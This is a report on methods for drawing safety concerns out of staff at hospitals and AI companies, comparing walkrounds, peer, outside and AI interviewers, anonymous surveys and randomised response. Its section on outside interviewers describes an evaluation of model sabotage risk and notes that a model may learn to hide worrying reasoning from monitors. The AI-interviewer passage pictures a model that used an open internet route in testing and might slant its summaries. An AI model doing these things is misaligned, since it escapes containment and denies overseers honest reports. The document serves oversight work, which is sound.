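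The visits made no measurable difference overall. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units scored 78.33 out of 100 on a questionnaire about attitudes to safety, and nurses in the control units scored 77.93. But nurses who remembered taking part scored higher than nurses in the control units who had not (81.01 against 74.88). They were also more likely to agree that senior leaders listened to them and cared about their concerns (71% against 54%).

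Thomas and colleagues conclude that visits by executives improve the attitudes of the staff who attend. The design doesn't support that, because they randomised units rather than individual nurses. Attendance was voluntary, some staff had to stay with their patients, and only about a third of the nurses in visited units who returned the second survey said they had taken part. Those who attended may have been less busy, or may already have trusted the executives.

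Other favourable evidence has a similar weakness. *High performing hospitals*, a review of research on what good hospitals have in common, cites a survey of 706 hospital units by Schwendimann and colleagues. Units where at least 60% of staff had experienced a visit had better attitudes to safety and more feedback on what managers had done, but well-run units may hold more visits. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* describes higher scores in nine areas in 2025 than in 2023, but it covers only one hospital and cannot separate the effect of the visits from other causes.

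Tucker and Singer (2013) give another reason for caution in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. Only two of the seven hospitals that took up an earlier visiting programme kept it going for three years. Those two reported improved attitudes, but nobody reported what happened at the other five.

They designed their own trial to avoid this problem. They randomly selected 92 US hospitals, then randomly assigned 24 of them to run an 18-month programme starting in January 2005, with the other 68 as controls. Senior managers, including chief executives and heads of nursing, each spent between half an hour and two hours watching people work in one part of the hospital. They also held meetings where staff could talk about safety. Afterwards they met the area's manager and some of its staff to decide what to fix, and the researchers encouraged them to tell everyone what they had done.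 Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving, on a five-point scale, before and after the programme.

Tucker and Singer expected the programme to help, but nurses' ratings fell by 0.17 points relative to the control hospitals, after adjusting for hospital size and other differences. The unadjusted fall was smaller, from 3.78 to 3.69, while the control hospitals stayed at about 3.8. The decline is small, the measure is rough, and the analysis leaves out the four of the 24 hospitals that never completed the programme, but the result is still disappointing for a programme that took 18 months of executives' time.

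The hospitals recorded 1,245 problems raised by staff, and in an average work area managers heard about 19 and acted on 11. Ratings improved more in areas where senior managers took responsibility for getting a larger share of the problems solved, and in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy. Solving the most serious problems made no detectable difference to the ratings, and areas that received more visits did, if anything, slightly worse.

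Two cases show how this could happen. On one ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare medicines at once. The chief operating officer said it seemed a little thing until you watched them do it. Managers and staff agreed to move to a larger room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In one emergency department, the manager spent an entire staff meeting having staff rank their problems, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

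At another hospital's emergency department, a programme for hearing staff's concerns turned into an inspection of the staff. Of the 22 problems recorded, 13 were lapses that managers had noted in an audit, such as unwashed hands and an unlocked cabinet. Nine of the solutions were to educate staff.

Tucker and Singer think that the harm came from asking people for their concerns and then not doing enough about them. This is plausible, and a safety officer at one of the hospitals said much the same. However, they did not randomise which problems managers took on or who was responsible for them, so well-run areas may have been better at both following up and improving. The result about easy problems also comes from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals. The visits may instead have made nurses more aware of existing problems. That would lower their ratings without making anyone less safe, and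 it might be a good sign for an organisation trying to find hazards. The researchers could not check this because the hospitals would not share their data on safety incidents.

Neither trial measured disclosure. In the second, researchers counted what nurses told executives, but nobody knows what the same nurses would have told a colleague or a stranger. The published examples give a hint, since staff mostly raised problems such as a leaking roof, slow laboratory results and a shortage of blood-pressure machines, which are safe to mention because no one in the room is to blame. Most items about individuals' behaviour came from the managers' own audit. This fits the view of a professor in Martin and colleagues' study, who believed that concerns about a colleague's behaviour would never come up on a safety round.

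This suggests that a head of research at an AI company who wants to ask engineers about hazards should first set aside some engineering time to fix what they report. The engineers will probably bring up test environments and missing tools, but they are much less likely to say that the head of research approved the last release too early.

### When a colleague asks

An interviewer who is a fellow engineer doesn't need to have the test environment explained. She can tell when an answer skips a step, and she knows what to ask next. She also has no say over anybody's pay. But she will keep working alongside the people she interviews. The sociologist Jennifer Platt pointed out in *On Interviewing One's Peers* (1981) how much this differs from the traditional picture of research interviews, in which the two people come from different social groups and are unlikely to meet again.

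Much of the research on interviewing peers concerns British family doctors (GPs), who have often interviewed each other. In *Qualitative research and the problem of judgement*, Chew-Graham, May and Perry drew on two sets of interviews with GPs, one about back pain and the other about drug misuse, to examine what happens when the researcher is also a clinician. When GPs knew the interviewer was a clinician, the researchers found access easier and thought the conversations were richer. But some interviewees felt she was scrutinising them, which makes people cautious.

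Another GP interviewed nine GPs, three rheumatologists and three physical therapists in north-west England about osteoarthritis, then asked them what it had been like to talk to a fellow professional. Although she had told them that there were no right or wrong answers, several GPs had treated the interview as a test, and five asked how they had done. One compared it to an oral exam and worried about having forgotten a whole branch of treatment. The same GP said that the interviewer was easier to talk to than someone outside the profession, because she understood.

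Both effects could easily occur in an engineering team. The engineer can describe the open route to a colleague in two sentences, with all the relevant detail. But if she only found it after three weeks of running tests in that environment, she may prefer not to say so to someone whose respect she wants. The interview then becomes a test of whether she is good at her job, and telling her at the start that it isn't one may not be enough, as it wasn't for the GPs.

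One of the physical therapists, perhaps unintentionally, suggested a way around this. He said that with another physiotherapist he would always be a little worried that the interviewer thought he was talking rubbish, whereas with a doctor he had a chance to air his views. A company could choose an interviewer from a neighbouring specialty, such as a security engineer to interview the people who train models. She would understand most of what they said, and they wouldn't expect her to judge their work.

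Peers also leave out what they both take for granted. If the engineer says "you know what the network rules are like", a colleague will probably nod, and the notes will contain nothing about them. An interviewer with strong opinions about the rules may also read those opinions into the answer. It helps to have someone from outside the specialty read the notes and mark every sentence she can't follow.

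Interviewees may also worry about gossip. One of the GPs laughed about colleagues being paranoid, but still wondered where the information was going. In a small company, an interviewer may be friends with the person who set up the network. Unlike an outside researcher, she has to keep working with the people she hears about, and she may find it hard to act normally around a colleague after hearing something bad about them.

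An interviewer's status also depends partly on how the person answering sees them. Richards and Emslie (2000) consider how professional roles influence an interview in *The 'doctor' or the 'girl from the University'?*, whose title gives two impressions an interviewer can make. The GP in north-west England found that interviewees could change how they saw her within one conversation. They sometimes treated her as an expert and sometimes as a student in need of a cautionary tale, and one seemed to forget that she was medically qualified. An engineer who interviews her colleagues on behalf of the head of safety might similarly see herself as a peer while they see her as management.

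All of this evidence about peers comes from interviewers' reflections and from replies to a question that people are likely to answer politely, since few will tell an interviewer to her face that she made them uncomfortable. It explains convincingly why a peer might hear more or less than someone else, but it can't show how large the difference is. Wider research on speaking up doesn't settle the matter either. MacMillan et al. (2020) point out that studies linking a sense of influence or authority to speaking up had looked at speaking up in general, not at warnings about harm.

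None of these researchers randomly assigned engineers to talk to a manager or a peer and compared what they said, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether engineers disclose more safety concerns to one or the other. Such a trial would not be hard to run. A company could train a few managers and engineers to ask the same questions, assign staff to them by lottery, and have someone who doesn't know who did which interview count the distinct concerns. Until someone tries this, the preference for peers over managers is a reasonable guess.

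### When an outsider asks

An outside interviewer can't hold up an employee's promotion and doesn't work with them day to day. The Gladstone interviews suggest that some employees of AI companies will tell outsiders things they would not say publicly. But an outsider has to learn how the work is done, often from the people whose work is in question, and usually needs the company's permission to interview staff.

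Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its evaluators read unredacted drafts and sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that there was no known reason to think the model's test results were unusually misleading.

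After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call on its Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had managed to interview only one employee, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies between what that person believed and what Anthropic had said.

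One interview is almost no evidence of what Anthropic's staff thought, but the design is worth copying because someone who hasn't read the official answer can't repeat it or feel obliged to defend it. METR also asked Anthropic to make the list accessible to its employees, so they could review what their employer had told the evaluators. This gives anyone who spots a mistake something specific to correct, which is easier than volunteering a criticism. A company can get both benefits by holding the interviews first and circulating the answers afterwards.

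The arrangement wasn't mainly meant to elicit safety concerns, and it has weaknesses for that purpose. The interviews were meant to test the company's answers, so a hazard that wasn't on METR's list might not have come up. It is also hard to know who responds to an open call on an employer's own system. A worried employee might be the first to volunteer, or might decide that volunteering would look disloyal. And because there was only one interviewee, any criticism that METR attributed to an employee would have been traceable to that person.

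Anthropic also reviewed the document before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood that the purpose was to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, and considered this reasonable given how sensitive the material was. Anthropic made no changes. But employees have to decide whether to talk before anyone knows how the review will go, and they may well assume that their employer will read whatever they say.

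Technical understanding also helped at another point in the review. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor them read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave the worrying parts out. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. An outsider who didn't know why this mattered would have had no reason to ask again, but METR asked for more detail. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

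In this case the company corrected itself in response to a question, without any employee having to contradict it. Disclosure of this kind is much easier, and a well-informed outsider may get a good deal of it. But sometimes the outsider still has to take the company's word. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into training the newer model.

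*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more regular and rigorous outside scrutiny of AI companies. Auditors would have secure access to internal records, model internals and staff interviews, with the level of access depending on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. They would have to disclose financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a sympathetic auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposals.

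A cooling-off period makes an auditor less likely to go easy on a former or future employer, but it also excludes some of the people who would ask the best questions. Someone who left a lab six months ago knows which test environments people distrust and what the engineers call them. After a couple of years she will be more independent, but the field changes so fast that the environments will probably be different.

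Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack expertise should subcontract or form consortia. For interviews, the simplest version is to send an independent interviewer to lead and a specialist to ask the technical follow-ups. But the specialist is more likely to know someone on the engineer's team. It may be better for the specialist to help with the questions beforehand, stay out of the room, and then read the notes with the names removed.

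An outsider can also ask basic questions without looking foolish. If they ask what "rerunning a flaky test" means, they may learn that it means running the test until it passes. A peer would know the phrase and not ask. This only works if the engineer is patient enough to explain and the outsider realises that the answer matters.

An outside interviewer usually can't fix the problem an engineer describes, but she can tell people with power over the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. That might persuade an engineer who has given up on her own management to talk, but it also makes talking riskier, because her remarks could reach the board. The proposal would also let companies correct factual errors before a report is final. This is fair to the company, but the person checking the facts may be a manager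 who can identify an engineer from a detail such as who had access to the network logs in March. Auditors should remove identifying details before the company checks the report, as well as before publication.

### When a machine asks

People may find it easier to admit things to a machine because it doesn't seem to judge them. Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). An animated figure on a screen interviewed participants about themselves. The researchers told some participants that the figure was automated and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed it was automated said they were less afraid to disclose things and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more openly.

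This is an experiment, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than anything available on peers. But the participants were talking about personal matters to researchers who had no power over their careers. For an engineer who worries about retaliation, a machine interviewer could remove any embarrassment without making retaliation less likely.

The software has improved a great deal since then, and AI systems can now hold open-ended interviews and follow up on what a person says. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI-led interviews brought out more information relevant to hiring. This is encouraging evidence that AI can ask questions well, but applicants want the interviewer to know as much as possible about what they can do, whereas an engineer with a safety concern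 may have good reasons to say as little as possible.

The clearest advantage of a machine interviewer is scale. Anthropic (2026) mentions a study of 81,000 Claude users that used Anthropic Interviewer, a tool for conducting many in-depth interviews. The study shows that the number of interviews no longer has to depend on an interviewer's available hours, though it doesn't show what staff would disclose, because the participants were customers. A machine could interview a whole department of 100 people in a week, including the one or two who know about a rare hazard. It could also ask everyone the opening question in the same words, which human interviewers find difficult.

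Interviewing the right person is only useful if she talks. A machine interviewer may recognise most of an engineer's technical vocabulary, but unless someone supplies the context, it won't have details such as her team's reorganisation last month or the fact that "the old cluster" means the one nobody is supposed to use. It may accept a vague answer that a colleague would question. It can also ask leading questions, and if its instructions contain one, it will repeat it in every interview. Someone should test the interview on a few volunteers and read those transcripts in full before the rest of the department sees it.

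The most important factor is who reads the transcript. If an employer uses interviewing software, the engineer probably has to log in with her company account, the company's servers may store every word, and an administrator or a lawyer may be able to retrieve it. A human interviewer can decide not to write something down, but software usually records everything and can be set up to keep even the sentences she typed and then deleted. If she thinks her vice-president might read the transcript, she is in effect answering her vice-president in writing. In that case, the software's friendly tone could do harm by encouraging her to say more than she would have chosen to.

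At an AI company, the interviewer may also be the model that worries her. She might have seen it use the open route during a test. She may reasonably doubt that it will summarise her account fairly, and whoever receives the summary should doubt it too. Using a different developer's model would avoid the problem but would send the company's secrets to a competitor. A simpler precaution is for someone outside her management chain to compare the summaries with the transcripts.

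An outside organisation could run the interviews, keep the transcripts, and give the company only a list of concerns whose wording each employee has approved. This is somewhat slower, and the outside organisation needs the same technical help as any other outsider, but an engineer who asks who will see what she types can get a specific answer. The machine can't guarantee that answer because it doesn't control the server, so whoever does should write it before the first interview, naming everyone who can open the transcript and the date it will be deleted.

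## Asking staff through anonymous surveys

An anonymous survey lets an engineer who has found an open route to the internet report it without talking to an interviewer, whether a manager, a colleague or a chatbot. The organisation can also count the answers, which makes little sense with a dozen interviews. But the organisation can't ask her what she meant, and in a small team she may have good reason to doubt that her answers are anonymous.

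### Running the survey

Whoever runs the survey should begin by listing everyone who might know of a hazard, including contractors and people who left recently. They should invite everyone on the list rather than a sample, because only one or two people may know about a particular hazard. A complete list also lets them calculate a response rate. For example, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and had a response rate of 7.6%, close to that of a similar survey of AI scientists. An employer should do much better, but even with a 70% response rate, the most frightened people may be among the 30% who don't reply.

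A survey can be anonymous or confidential. In a confidential survey, an outside firm might hold a list linking names to answers and promise not to pass it on. The firm can then ask people to clarify their answers, which helps when the subject is technical and not very sensitive, as when Anthropic surveys its staff about what a new model can do. Anonymity is usually better for safety concerns, because a court or a determined executive can demand the list.

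A survey described as anonymous also has to be anonymous. If each invitation contains a personal link, the survey is confidential at best. A shared link avoids this but lets people answer twice. To prevent both problems, staff can draw single-use codes from a box, with nobody recording who took which code.

Schwarz's *Self-reports* (1999), a review of research on questionnaires, concludes that the wording, format and context of questions strongly influence what people report. The survey should open with a definition of a safety concern and a note that staff don't have to prove one. Otherwise, engineers who think they need solid data may leave out their early worries.

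A survey result that combines several subjects is hard to interpret. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The headline presents this as 82% staying quiet on safety, but the figure would include someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy, so the share who kept quiet about safety could be a good deal lower.

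The table shows some faulty survey items and possible replacements.

| Faulty item | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| My coworkers always follow safety procedures. (Agree or disagree) | Invites a flattering answer, and nobody can know about "always" | In the past three months, how many times did you see someone skip a step in a test procedure? |
| Have you ever kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern? | Asks about three subjects over an unlimited period | In the past 12 months, have you had a safety concern about a system here? If so, did you tell anyone who could act on it? |
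| How worried are you about our rushed release schedule? | Assumes that the schedule is rushed | Does the release schedule leave too little time for testing, too much, or about the right amount? |
| Do you feel able to raise concerns? | Asks for a general impression of oneself | What happened the last time you raised a concern? |

Each replacement question also needs an option for people who don't know or would rather not say. Otherwise they have to guess, lie or abandon the survey.

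Before the survey goes out, five or six people from another department should fill it in and explain how they understood each question. It is also worth asking a colleague to guess who wrote which answers, because if she can tell, a manager could too.

The survey might stay open for two or three weeks, with reminders sent to everyone because nobody knows who has already answered. Staff should be able to complete it alone on their own devices. Someone has to read the written comments every day, since a warning about an open internet route shouldn't wait until the survey closes. The report on the results should go to everyone who was invited and include the exact questions, the number of people invited, the number who answered each question, and what management will do next. It should leave out results for very small groups.

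### What fixed-choice questions miss

Fixed-choice questions cover only the hazards their author has thought of, so the survey also needs an open question.

In *What Likert Scales Cannot See*, Ayres, May and colleagues compared fixed and open questions in a January and February 2026 survey of 335 engineering professionals in 22 countries. (A Likert scale asks people to choose a point between, for example, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree".) After the fixed questions, the survey invited people to describe any experiences of workplace pressure they thought important for the study. Of the 335, 187 (56%) wrote something, and the median response was 14 words long.

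On the fixed scale, 63% of respondents reported pressure over their hours. In the comments, one person wrote that staff had to work longer hours than the records showed. Another described acting first and seeking approval afterwards. A third said that the deadline never changed however late the project ran, which led to shortcuts. A scale might have recorded all three as being under pressure. The comments are much more useful to someone looking for hazards because they also show which safeguard had failed.

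Ayres and colleagues left informal practices like these out of their fixed questions, arguing that naming a practice can put the idea in people's heads or distress them. This seems too cautious as a general rule. A comment that mentions unrecorded hours can't show whether the practice affects five people or two hundred, but the next survey can ask how many hours people worked last month without recording them. The open question also prompted people, since it mentioned pressure and came after a series of questions about it.

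O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers both closed and open questions. When the researchers chose from a list of possible harms taken from a survey of the UK public, they most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. An open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. The largest categories in these answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 4% were about privacy, and about 5% named hype.

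These results don't contradict each other, because one question let people choose several harms and the other asked for their single greatest worry. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, but many of the others may still worry about it. The survey took place in mid-2024 and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so it is weak evidence of what current staff at AI companies think.

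A safety survey that asks for only one worry may miss a safety concern. The engineer might write about deadlines and leave out the open route because it comes second on her list. Asking "What, if anything, worries you about the systems you work on?" lets her mention both.

Someone then has to sort the comments. In O'Donovan's team, one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the group later settled on 51. Their choices affected the ranking, since a single category for malicious use and misuse would have been far larger than any other. Categories are fine for common complaints, but a hazard that only one person mentions can go unnoticed in a category called "infrastructure", so someone who knows the systems should read every comment in full.

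### What privacy does to answers

Most research on privacy in surveys uses questions about drugs, sex, drinking and petty crime. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviews this research and concludes that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the person has anything embarrassing to report. In seven studies of illegal drug use, people who filled in the questionnaire themselves reported drug use more often than people who answered an interviewer, by a median factor of 1.3 (for example, about 13% instead of 10%).

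People can admit to more in a survey without answering more accurately, so it helps to check their answers against records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) did this in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigning recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web survey. Graduates disclosed more unflattering information on the web than to the interviewer, and their answers were more accurate.

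Removing the interviewer seems to matter more than switching from paper to a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with 125,672 participants. All participants answered anonymously, on paper or on a computer, without an interviewer asking the questions. Admissions were 1.19 times as common on a computer, so if 10% admitted a behaviour on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer. The ratio was highest for questions about sex (1.29). The differences for delinquency (1.14) and for being a victim of abuse or attempting suicide (1.07) could have been due to chance.

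The difference also tended to be larger when people answered alone than in a group, which is a reason not to have a team fill in a safety survey together at the end of a meeting. But the median age in these samples was 19, and the surveys date from 1991 to 2010. Engineers today know how much a company laptop can record, and they may trust it less than paper.

*The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000) tested anonymity itself, which none of those comparisons did. The researchers gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and promised them either anonymity or confidentiality. For 79 of the students, the researchers had independent information about whether they had cheated. Of those who had, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity.

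The 49-point gap is very large, and is probably the best evidence in favour of anonymous surveys. If all 79 students had cheated and half were in each group, chance could move the gap by about 19 points either way, and by more if fewer had cheated. A university can punish cheating, so the students were in a position a little like an employee's. Ong and Weiss also told some students that a behaviour was common and others that it was rare, and this made no difference. An employer therefore probably gains little by telling staff at the start of a survey that many engineers have concerns, and doing so might lead them to invent some.

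People also have to believe that they are anonymous. Hite, Voelker and Robertson point out that most definitions of anonymity are technical and often ignore how people perceive it. *Comparison of Three Interview Methods on Response Pattern* (Haghdoost, Baneshi and colleagues, 2013) provides a possible example. Interviewers in three Iranian cities assured 899 people of anonymity and asked them about drinking, drug use and sexual behaviour among people they knew. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the odds of disclosing drinking or drug use were about a quarter lower at home or by telephone than on the street.

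The researchers think that people on the street felt more anonymous because the interviewer didn't know their address or phone number. They didn't test this, and people who walk alone in busy streets may just know more drinkers. But the explanation is plausible, and an employee who receives an "anonymous" survey that greets her by name has a similar reason to doubt that her answers are anonymous.

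Anonymity doesn't remove every reason to distort an answer. *Are employee surveys biased?* (CHAS, 2021) describes safety surveys that Keiser and Payne (2019) gave to 746 laboratory staff and students at a US university, 123 laboratory personnel at a university in Qatar and 107 employees of a Qatari oil and gas company. The surveys included questions meant to identify people who claim unlikely virtues. These people described safety more favourably, especially at the two universities. The survey at the university in Qatar collected no identifying information, yet the pattern there extended to injuries and near misses. People may have been protecting their laboratory's reputation or avoiding the extra training that a bad result might lead to.

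The evidence from the oil company was weaker. It did not show that people who identified themselves were trying harder to look good, but 96 of the 107 had given an employee number, which left only 11 anonymous people for comparison. In the first and third surveys, questions about perceived risk and actual incidents seemed less vulnerable to people trying to look good than questions about knowledge, behaviour or the general climate. This supports asking how often someone skipped a test step rather than whether coworkers are careful.

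Anonymity may also make people careless. According to The Psychologist, Lelkes and colleagues argue in a 2012 paper that complete anonymity makes self-reports less accurate. They suggest it may encourage half-hearted answers from students who have to fill in questionnaires for their courses. An engineer who volunteers an answer about a hazard has more reason to take care, though she might well click through a compulsory annual survey.

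Very little of this evidence concerns workplace hazards. People who admit to taking drugs are confessing to their own behavior, whereas an engineer is reporting a problem that may be her manager's fault or nobody's. She has less reason to feel ashamed and possibly more reason to fear retaliation. Anonymity could therefore help her more than it helped the students, or less if she expects nobody to act on her report.

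### The case against anonymity

In a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, quoted in Ombuds Blog's *HBR Article Poses Questions for Ombuds* (2016), management professors Detert and Burris object to relying on anonymous feedback at all. They argue that anonymity underscores the risks of speaking up and gets in the way of solving the problem. The first objection also applies to hotlines and scripted skip-level meetings.

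The second objection is more serious for technical hazards. Suppose the engineer writes only that "a test environment isn't properly sealed", and the company has nine test environments. Nobody can ask her which one she means or how she knows. If she adds enough detail for someone to find the fault, she may reveal who she is. A manager may even spend more time guessing who wrote the comment than looking for the fault.

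Anonymity probably sends the signal that Detert and Burris describe, but someone who already fears her manager learns little from it, and withdrawing the survey wouldn't make her feel safer. A company can reduce both problems by inviting people who are willing to talk to leave contact details, stored separately from their answers. It should also fix something that staff have raised under their own names, and tell everyone about it.

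### How background questions identify people

Suppose a company surveys its 200 staff without asking for names, but does ask for each person's team, length of service and site. If there are 10 teams, 4 bands for length of service and 3 sites, the answers divide the staff into 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 possible groups, with an average of fewer than two people in each.

| Background questions | Possible groups | Average number of staff in each |
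|---|---|---|
| Site | 3 | 67 |
| Team | 10 | 20 |
| Team and length of service | 40 | 5 |
| Team, length of service and site | 120 | 1.7 |

The average understates how exposed some people are. If the 200 were spread over the 120 groups at random, about 38 would be alone in their group. Another 63 or so would share a group with one colleague, and each could work out the other's answers by subtracting her own from the group's results. In a real company, a whole team may work at one site, so many groups would be larger or empty. But that makes the exceptions easier to recognise, such as the one new member who works somewhere else.

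Boeing has also surveyed its staff, but the same questions would be much less risky there because an average group would contain more than a thousand people.

Surveys usually protect anonymity by setting a minimum group size, for example by reporting no results for groups with fewer than ten answers. A minimum of five is less restrictive but makes it easier for a curious manager to guess who gave an answer, so ten seems safer for questions about hazards.

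A minimum group size doesn't protect people if everyone in the group gives the same answer. If all ten members of a team say they have kept quiet about a concern, their manager knows what each of them said. Two tables can also together reveal an answer that neither reveals alone. Suppose one table shows that 6 of the 20 people in a team have an unreported concern, and another shows that 5 of the 19 who have been there for more than a year have one. Both groups are large enough, but comparing the tables shows that the newcomer has a concern.

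The minimum also applies only to the published report. Anyone who can open the original file can see all the combinations of background answers, so it is safest not to ask background questions at all. If the company needs a comparison, it should decide in advance which one. If it only wants to know whether sites differ, it has no reason to ask about teams.

### Randomised response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to estimate how many people would truthfully say yes to a sensitive question without learning any individual's true answer. It adds chance to each person's reply and then corrects the total for it.

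The survey would show everyone two statements: "I know of a serious hazard that nobody has reported" and "I do not know of a serious hazard that nobody has reported". Each respondent privately uses a chance event to decide which statement to answer. For instance, a respondent might answer the first if her mother was born between January and September, and the second otherwise. She then answers yes or no without revealing which statement she used. Her employer is much less likely to know her mother's birth month than her own.

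Let *p* be the probability of getting the first statement, which is about 0.75 with birth months. Let *s* be the true share of staff who know of an unreported hazard. Some people say yes because they know of a hazard and got the first statement. Others say yes because they don't know of one and got the second. If everyone follows the instructions, the expected share of yes answers is:

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)

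Setting this equal to the observed share and solving for *s* gives Warner's estimate:

*s* = (observed yes share + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose 200 people answer and 35% say yes. The estimated share of staff who know of a hazard is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. A person who said yes still has some protection. If the true share is 20%, her answer raises the chance that she knows of a hazard from 20% to about 43%, so a manager who assumed she did would more likely be wrong than right.

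This cover makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) / 0.5, or about 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 33%. If the same 200 people had answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200), or about 2.8 points. The randomised survey would need nearly six times as many people to match that precision.

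Both standard errors apply if the 200 staff are a random sample from a much larger workforce. If the 200 are the company's entire staff and all of them answer, truthful direct answers would have no sampling error. Randomised response would still have a standard error of about 6.1 points, because the chance event adds noise.

A higher *p* gives a more precise estimate but less privacy. With *p* at 0.9 and the true share still at 20%, the standard error falls to about 3.9 points, but there is now a 69% chance that a person who answers yes knows of a hazard. If people distrust the procedure and answer no whichever statement they get, the estimate will be too low.

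The comparison with truthful direct answers is a little unfair, since people might not answer a direct question truthfully. But if anonymity alone makes them honest, the company doesn't need the extra noise. Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, show that people can be much more willing to answer sensitive questions if they enter the answers on a tablet themselves instead of telling an interviewer. They present this as an alternative to more complicated techniques.

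Randomised response also doesn't reveal what the hazard is. A company that learns that about 20% of its staff know of an unreported hazard has a good reason to keep asking, but still doesn't know where to look.

### Small technical teams

The technique does not work in a team of eight. If the true share were 20% and *p* were 0.75, the standard error would be about 34 points. Even if nobody knew of a hazard, two people on average would say yes because of the second statement. If only one person said yes, the estimated share would be minus 25%.

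A small team can't have both reliable anonymity and its own survey results. The company should pool the team's answers with those of other teams and report only the combined results. It can also leave out background questions and add a box for written comments, which someone outside the management chain can reword before managers see them.

Rewording a comment cannot always hide who wrote it. If only eight people use the test environment, any useful description of its open route narrows the possible sources to those eight. The company should tell staff this before they start the survey, so that they can decide how much to write. It also should not treat silence from that team as reassurance, because its members have the most reason to doubt their anonymity.

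### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

An outside organisation can pool answers across companies, but it has to check that respondents work there. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which The Information describes as a Berlin organisation that researches and advocates protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, faces this problem in its 2026 survey. It invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to respond. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it.

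The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. It asks about awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. These questions are better for finding out why staff keep quiet than for locating a particular open route.

AIWI says it records no IP addresses and uses no cookies. Every question is optional, including the one about the person's employer, and any contact details stay separate from the answers. People on a work device or an insecure network can scan a code to switch to a private one. Those who would rather talk can book an encrypted video interview, and AIWI explains how to do so with an email alias.

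To check that respondents are insiders, AIWI uses what it knows from its recruitment routes, which it calls "verified entry points". It also includes trivial questions that only someone inside these organisations should be able to answer, monitors metadata on survey completion, and looks for inconsistent navigation. After collecting the answers, it removes contradictory data that suggest bad faith.

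These checks conflict with the privacy measures. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the same page where it says it monitors completion metadata. It may mean that it records how people move through the survey but nothing about their device or location. If so, it should say exactly what it stores, because the people it most wants to hear from are likely to notice the contradiction.

The insider questions can also reveal where a respondent works. If only OpenAI staff could answer one of them, a correct answer identifies the employer even if the respondent chose not to name it. A recruitment link sent to only a few people at one company further narrows down who the respondent could be. But former employees could answer the same questions, and so could anyone who heard the answers from a friend at the company. A question obscure enough to exclude all of these people would also exclude some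 current employees.

Removing contradictory answers could exclude the most cautious people. An engineer might give a false team and length of service so that her employer won't recognise her. Her answers may then look like an impostor's, even though what she says about safety is true. AIWI could reduce this problem by telling people to skip a background question rather than answer it falsely.

Another approach would be to divide the information between two organisations. The first could confirm that a person works at an AI company and give her a single-use code, without recording which code she received. The second could collect the answers without learning her name. But she would have to prove her employment to the first organisation, and doing so through her work email would leave a trace on her employer's system.

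AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet. It says it won't compare or rank companies, so staff have less reason to make their own employer look good. The percentages will describe only the people who chose to answer, because nobody knows how many others saw the link and ignored it. Employees who already worry about retaliation may be more likely to respond because AIWI campaigns on the subject, or less likely because they are afraid to visit its website. Readers could judge the results better if AIWI also published how many responses came from each recruitment route and how many it removed at each check, as long as those numbers are large enough not to identify anyone.

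## Following up answers without changing them

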